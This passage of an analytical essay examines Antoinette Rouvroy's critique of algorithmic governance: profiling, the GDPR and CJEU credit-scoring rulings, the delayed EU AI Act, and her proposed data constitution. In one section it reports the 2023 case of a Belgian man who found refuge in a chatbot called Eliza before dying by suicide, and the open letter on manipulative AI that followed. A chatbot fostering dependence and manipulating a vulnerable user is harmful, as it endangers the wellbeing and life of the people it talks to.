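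In her abstract for the 2024 Rotterdam colloquium, on the Erasmus University Rotterdam page, she defines algorithmic realism more fully, as the "self-defeating utopia" of replacing human representation with computation in the hope that black boxes will resolve what is too complex for the human mind. She repeats that the opacity of algorithms is a less serious problem than "the denial of the opacity of the world itself". In her view, people have to talk, imagine and interpret things together because the world is never fully determined.

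But a forecast can be consistent with all of this. When a model gives a borrower a 12% chance of default, what the borrower will do is still uncertain. The bank denies that uncertainty later, if it refuses the loan because of the 12% and treats the matter as closed. Rouvroy's criticism therefore fits what organisations do with forecasts better than it fits the calculations.

Algorithmic realism became a regular theme of her talks. The University of Namur lists a June 2023 talk on its "Adieu to the Real" and a keynote that December on the danger it poses to justice. On 17 July, between the two, Rouvroy presented *Capitalism on Algorithmic Steroïd* (2023) at a symposium in Berkeley. In August 2025 she published an eight-page entry on algorithmic realism in a French critical dictionary of AI. The titles show that her name for the problem lasted, but not whether she had answered the objection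 about probabilities.

### The letter on manipulative AI

In spring 2023 Rouvroy signed a much more practical text, after a Belgian man in his thirties, a father of two, died by suicide. According to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*, he had grown increasingly anxious and found refuge in a chatbot called Eliza, made by a US start-up. He died six weeks after he began talking to it. His wife told the newspaper *La Libre* that without Eliza he would still be alive. She knew him and had reason to think so, but one family's testimony cannot establish what he would otherwise have done.

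Within days, about fifty Belgian academics called for stronger European rules in an open letter, "We are not ready for manipulative AI". The University of Namur lists it under the names of Rouvroy and two colleagues, Degrave and Poullet, and dates it 3 April 2023. Because it is a joint text, its wording is weaker evidence of her own views than an interview would be.

Tafani's *[Un'alternativa a] Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), part of an exchange on an Italian mailing list, quotes long extracts from the letter. The signatories argued that people bond with anything that seems to be someone, even when they don't mean to, and that this exposes them to manipulation, so a label telling them they are talking to a machine is not enough. Yet the original proposal for the EU's AI Act asked little more than that of chatbots, which it did not class as high-risk. It banned only manipulation that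 led to physical or mental harm, which is hard to prove. The signatories wanted authorities to act in the meantime through data protection and consumer law and, "if need be", through targeted moratoria.

A chatbot doesn't fit easily into Rouvroy's earlier account of power. The profiling she had described works on signals that people give off without intending to, and has little to do with any one person. Eliza's user, however, typed out his fears and received replies in words. Still, in both cases people respond by reflex, before they have had time to think, and knowing how the system works may not protect them.

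The Belgian letter appeared shortly after "Pause Giant AI Experiments", a more famous open letter that called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems. Tafani preferred the Belgian one. She wrote that talk of superhuman minds makes AI companies look like Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who conjures up a force he can't control, when they are more like the wolf luring the little pigs to eat them. Rouvroy's signature on the Belgian letter doesn't show that she agrees with this comparison. In her available talks and interviews, Rouvroy doesn't say whether she thinks AI could escape human control or cause a global catastrophe. Her 2024 abstract uses the phrase "existential challenge" about the survival of critique rather than of humanity.

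### Musk, Trump and "force without law"

Rouvroy's early interviews are mostly about anonymous processes, but her later work discusses powerful individuals more often. On 25 April 2022, Twitter's board accepted Elon Musk's offer to buy the company. In an interview five days later, which the University of Namur lists under a quotation from her, Rouvroy said Musk was creating a space for himself in which he would be almost sovereign.

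She explained such power in her conversation with Athanasiadou and colleagues that year, saying that the largest technology companies now make something like laws, enforce them and judge disputes about them, yet answer only to their shareholders. A social network does this when it writes its rules on speech, removes a post and rejects the user's appeal. The comparison has limits, since a platform can close an account but can't imprison the user, and national courts can overrule it.

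In the same conversation she described a new digital populism in which crowds form online for or against a person. Her example was Donald Trump, whose name, she said, was a brand before he became president. She thought he had turned politics into the branding of an insurrection against the state.

On 10 January 2025, ten days before Trump returned to office, Rouvroy published a French article called "Force sans loi" ("Force without law"), on "hyperagents", algorithmic capitalism and democratic crises. A Spanish essay with "the Trump-Musk era" in its title followed on 1 May. The French title seems to reverse "Force of Law", an essay by Jacques Derrida that Rouvroy cited in a 2016 interview when she argued that following a calculation is not deciding. In that interview, she worried about officials who leave their decisions to a machine. Musk and Trump raise nearly the opposite problem, because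 both decide readily.

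## What does she think should be done?

Rouvroy's proposals grew more ambitious over the years. In 2014 she wanted lawmakers and professional bodies to supervise profiling. In 2020 she asked for tougher competition law and less data, and by 2022 she was suggesting a constitution that would bind companies as well as states. Throughout, she argued that rights over one's own data do not address most of the problem.

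### From supervision to competition law

Rouvroy (2014) told the statisticians that supervision should depend on whose interests an organisation serves. A hospital and its patients mostly want the same thing, so sorting patients into treatment profiles can help both. An airline wants travellers to pay as much as possible, which is against their interests. She said the law should not treat a hospital like a merchant, and that the weaker party, who often doesn't know about the profile, needs a way to contest it.

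She also wanted professional codes for the people who design such systems. She did not believe anyone could make algorithms transparent, because they are too technical for most people and companies and armies can claim secrecy. She said people needed more public space rather than more privacy.

By March 2020 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was in force and Brussels had set up an expert group on AI ethics. Rouvroy, who had joined a similar group in 2016, told the Green European Journal that Europe needed strong competition law and suitable fines instead. She said that a few American companies held most of the data, outside democratic control, and that even the Red Cross had to make contracts with them to reunite families after an earthquake.

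The EU has since moved in this direction. Its Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, allows fines of up to 10% of a large platform's worldwide turnover. In April 2025 the European Commission issued the first two fines, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Meta had required users either to accept advertising based on their combined personal data or to pay for a version without adverts, and the Commission found that this was not a proper choice.

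Competition law deals with dominance, but a small company can profile people too. If regulators split Meta into five companies, all five would still have reason to predict who is likely to buy what. More competition would not address Rouvroy's 2022 complaint that nothing limits the growth of "competing digital corporations".

She also had advice for citizens. In 2020 she said that being outraged on Facebook "feeds the beast", because an angry post produces data and advertising income whatever its politics. She thought opposition works when people make something tangible together, such as a house or a vegetable garden. A shared garden may well build trust among neighbours, but it won't change how a bank scores them. She didn't rely on such projects alone, and in 2023 she signed the open letter on manipulative AI.

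### Data as toxic waste

In the same 2020 interview, Rouvroy called data "toxic waste". Most data mean nothing when an organisation collects them, she said, and are worth keeping only because someone might use them later. Like nuclear waste, they cannot be recalled once released. She wanted rules on how organisations use data, as well as openness about where the data come from, where they go and what they are good for.

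The GDPR already requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes, take no more than they need, and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Rouvroy wanted to go further and have data treated by default as a hazard rather than an asset.

She supported the comparison with a weak example, saying that the smallest Google query uses an incredible amount of energy. In 2009, Google put a query's energy use at 0.3 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for just under two minutes. The total energy use is large because people make billions of queries.

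Two years later she told Athanasiadou and colleagues that she had meant the comparison as "a provocation" against dataism, the belief that data are the main source of value. She still defended one part of it, saying that data, like toxic waste, cost more to get rid of than to store. She wondered whether thinking this way might help people recover "the intelligence of limitations".

Athanasiadou pointed out that large-scale computing allowed people to begin to understand climate change. She suggested that the waste might lie in using that power for surveillance, financial speculation and spam. Rouvroy agreed at once, replying, "It is a matter of use!" In 2014 she had already acknowledged big data's value to climate science.

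But her answer weakens the comparison with toxic waste, which is dangerous whoever owns it and whatever they intend. If data help or harm depending on their use, they are more like a chemical that a factory must handle with care. Old records can also become valuable in ways nobody planned. Naval officers once noted the wind in their logbooks to help them navigate, and climate researchers now use those notes to reconstruct past weather. A rule that treated leftover data as waste might have destroyed the logbooks. Her case for restraint is much stronger for shopping records, which a lender can use against the shopper, than for wind speeds.

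Stiegler, who opposed any ban on big data, said in his published discussion with Rouvroy that he hoped automation could give everyone the free time for thought that only nobles had in ancient Greece, if societies found a way to share it out. Rouvroy called his institute's work important but did not take up this plan.

### Consent as a collective right

In 2022 Rouvroy proposed that consent to data processing should be "as much a collective as an individual right". She modelled this on the principle that a government is legitimate only if the governed consent to it. She thought data protection law had borrowed too much from medical ethics, in which a patient consents to what a doctor does to their own body.

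A profile doesn't describe anyone in particular, but it affects the options open to many people. At the Pompidou she said that someone who never goes online can still be profiled through a neighbour who does. Suppose a lender offers vouchers to residents of a district of 10,000 people who let it study their bank records. Two hundred accept, and 30 of them (15%) turn out to have missed payments, compared with 5% in the rest of the city. The lender then raises its rates for the whole district. The other 9,800 residents agreed to nothing, and refusing the voucher did not protect them. Even if the 200 read the whole form, they could not consent on their neighbours' behalf.

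Individual consent is often weak even when only one person's data are involved. In 2014 Rouvroy cited the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein on why people rarely change a default setting. Changing it takes effort, people assume that experts chose it, and they fear losing something they already have, such as a personalised service.

She did not explain how a group would give its consent. A vote might make things worse, because if higher rates in one district let the lender cut rates slightly everywhere else, the rest of the city has a reason to vote for the profile. Collective consent would protect the district only if its residents had a veto, or if a law ruled out some profiles whatever the majority wanted.

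### Is the GDPR too centred on the individual?

Rouvroy told the Green European Journal that the GDPR is "too focused on the individual" and that consent offers very little protection. At the Pompidou she said individual rights were necessary but did not apply to what she was describing.

The GDPR depends less on consent than this criticism suggests. Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data, and the duties on purpose and storage apply whichever ground an organisation uses. Article 22 also gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Rouvroy had quoted a draft of this rule to the statisticians with approval, noting that French law had contained a version since 1978.

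The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but cited trade secrecy when she asked what information went into hers and how it was weighted. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

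The judges described scoring much as Rouvroy describes profiling. They ruled that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said a poor score almost always led banks to refuse the loan. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it lacked the information.

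The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that individuals do not have to invoke. This partly answers Rouvroy, because a regulator does not have to wait for each borrower to complain. The exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises require safeguards, normally including the right to human review.

The GDPR also lets non-profit bodies represent the people affected. In April 2022 the same court ruled, in a case between Meta and Germany's federation of consumer organisations, that national law may let an association sue without a mandate from any particular user. An EU directive on representative actions, which has applied since June 2023, extended such lawsuits across the member states. An association could therefore sue over the lender's treatment of the postcode without getting 9,800 residents to sign up.

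It would still need a rule that the lender had broken, and here Rouvroy's criticism holds. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data, so a lender can look for patterns in anonymised records, and the regulation applies only when the lender uses those patterns on someone. A lender may also avoid Article 22 if an employee really weighs the score against other evidence. Associations mostly enforce the rights of identifiable individuals, even when thousands of them share the same grievance.

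At the time of the SCHUFA case, German law had a better example of collective protection. It prohibited using scores based on address data alone, which protected everyone in a postcode, including people who had never heard of the lender. But the provision's future was uncertain, because the referring court seriously doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR.

### Explanations and reasons

The law firm Arthur Cox noted that the SCHUFA judgment did not settle how much an organisation must explain. The court addressed this in February 2025. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data Dun & Bradstreet used and how. It might help to tell him how far different data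 would have changed the result.

The court added that handing over the algorithm is not enough, which fits Rouvroy's doubts about transparency. The judges also provided a way around trade secrecy, which she had named as an obstacle. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

An explanation of this kind is not yet a reason in Rouvroy's sense. Suppose the operator tells a customer that he would have got the phone if he lived two streets away. He now understands the calculation and can correct the address if it is wrong, but nobody has told him why his address should matter. Rouvroy's test of a just decision is whether its maker can stand by the reasons for it. In her 2016 interview, she applied this test to an imagined robot judge that could instantly read every relevant ruling, clear the backlog of cases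 and deliver a sort of average of all judges' wisdom. By her test, a verdict would not be just merely because it agreed with that average.

Her standard is demanding, and many human decisions fail it too, such as when a clerk refuses everyone below a fixed income without considering their circumstances. The standard makes good sense for parole, where a person's liberty is at stake, but it's impractical for a phone company to write a reasoned judgment for every €10 contract.

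Rouvroy took contestability further in her Copenhagen lecture. In the abstract published by the University of Copenhagen, she argued that predictive profiles are not meant to be true or false, and she called for "spaces of critique beyond judgments of accuracy and error". She also wanted room for "projects without predictions", meaning plans that people make together because they want something, whether or not the data suggest it is likely. On this view, the Austrian customer should be able to dispute his score and also have somewhere to ask whether a credit score ought to decide who gets a phone. A parliamentary committee could hear that question, though she proposes no particular institution in the abstract.

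### The AI Act

Rouvroy was scathing about the EU's AI Act in draft. In a note to the 2022 interview, she cited the Commission's 2021 proposal as a perfect statement of the "central dogma of western digital capitalism", that growth and well-being increasingly depend on "the value created by data". She may have named the wrong document, because a nearly identical sentence appears in the introduction to the Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI. In another note, she dismissed efforts to fit AI to "European values" as a way to win the trust of consumers and industry and convert them to dataism.

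The European Commission does have commercial hopes for the law, which its *AI Act* page says "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". But that motive doesn't determine whether the rules help. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes three of Rouvroy's main examples, which are credit scoring, recruitment and the pricing of life and health insurance. Providers of such systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible.

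Most of these duties do not apply yet. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted a package of changes, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the rules for standalone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, with a further deadline in August 2028. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system was not delayed and took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also says that the law applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

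The package also eases obligations for smaller organisations and extends the restrictions on harmful uses to sexual deepfakes made without consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay. Not all of the law's critics wanted more regulation. Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only bought Brussels time. Until December 2027, a European borrower who objects to a score has to rely mainly on the GDPR and the two court rulings.

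### Who would write the constitution?

Rouvroy thought the debate about regulation had missed a more basic question, because ordinary regulation leaves each company free to pursue its own objective function within the rules and nobody sets an overall limit. "Very tentatively", she suggested a transnational constitution for the data-driven world. It would bind companies as well as states and citizens, and protect those who leave no data, such as future generations and people in poorly connected regions. She also considered building 5G networks a constitutional matter, because it transforms how people live but is not presented to them as a choice.

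She drew on the American legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld, who sees democracy as a people holding itself to its own commitments over time, not as obedience to current opinion. The 2026 delay is a good example of what worries her. Legislators promised protection against high-risk systems, then postponed it before it had begun. A constitution would make such a delay harder, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct. If Raposo is right that the Act's requirements are too demanding, Europe would find it hard to relax them.

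Rouvroy did not say who would write the text. Governments are the obvious candidates, but she had said in 2020 that they depend on the companies they would have to restrain. An elected assembly would be more independent, though future generations could not vote for it. Wales has had a commissioner to speak for them since 2016, but the post's powers are mainly advisory. The question is difficult partly because she uses "constitution" in two ways, sometimes for a legal document and sometimes for an act of imagination addressed to "a people who are missing", a phrase from Deleuze. An act of imagination needs no delegates, but it can't be legally enforced.

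Enforcement would be just as hard. The nearest model is the EU, where the Court of Justice interpreted a shared law and German courts had to apply its ruling to SCHUFA's scores. This works because the member states have agreed to obey the court. The United States and China, where most of the largest technology companies are based, have made no similar commitment.

Her call for European investment in databases and AI raises a more immediate problem, because in the same answer she compared data to toxic waste. She said Europe was behind its competitors and had less data, except in some centralised sectors such as health care in France and Belgium. The two positions are compatible if public bodies collect data for a stated purpose, such as medical research, and delete what they don't need. That would also fit her earlier distinction between hospitals and merchants. But anyone who wants to catch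 up with Google has a strong reason to keep everything, because nobody knows which data will turn out to be useful. Rouvroy did not say which aim should take priority, although she expected climate and the environment to matter more than AI in future international competition.
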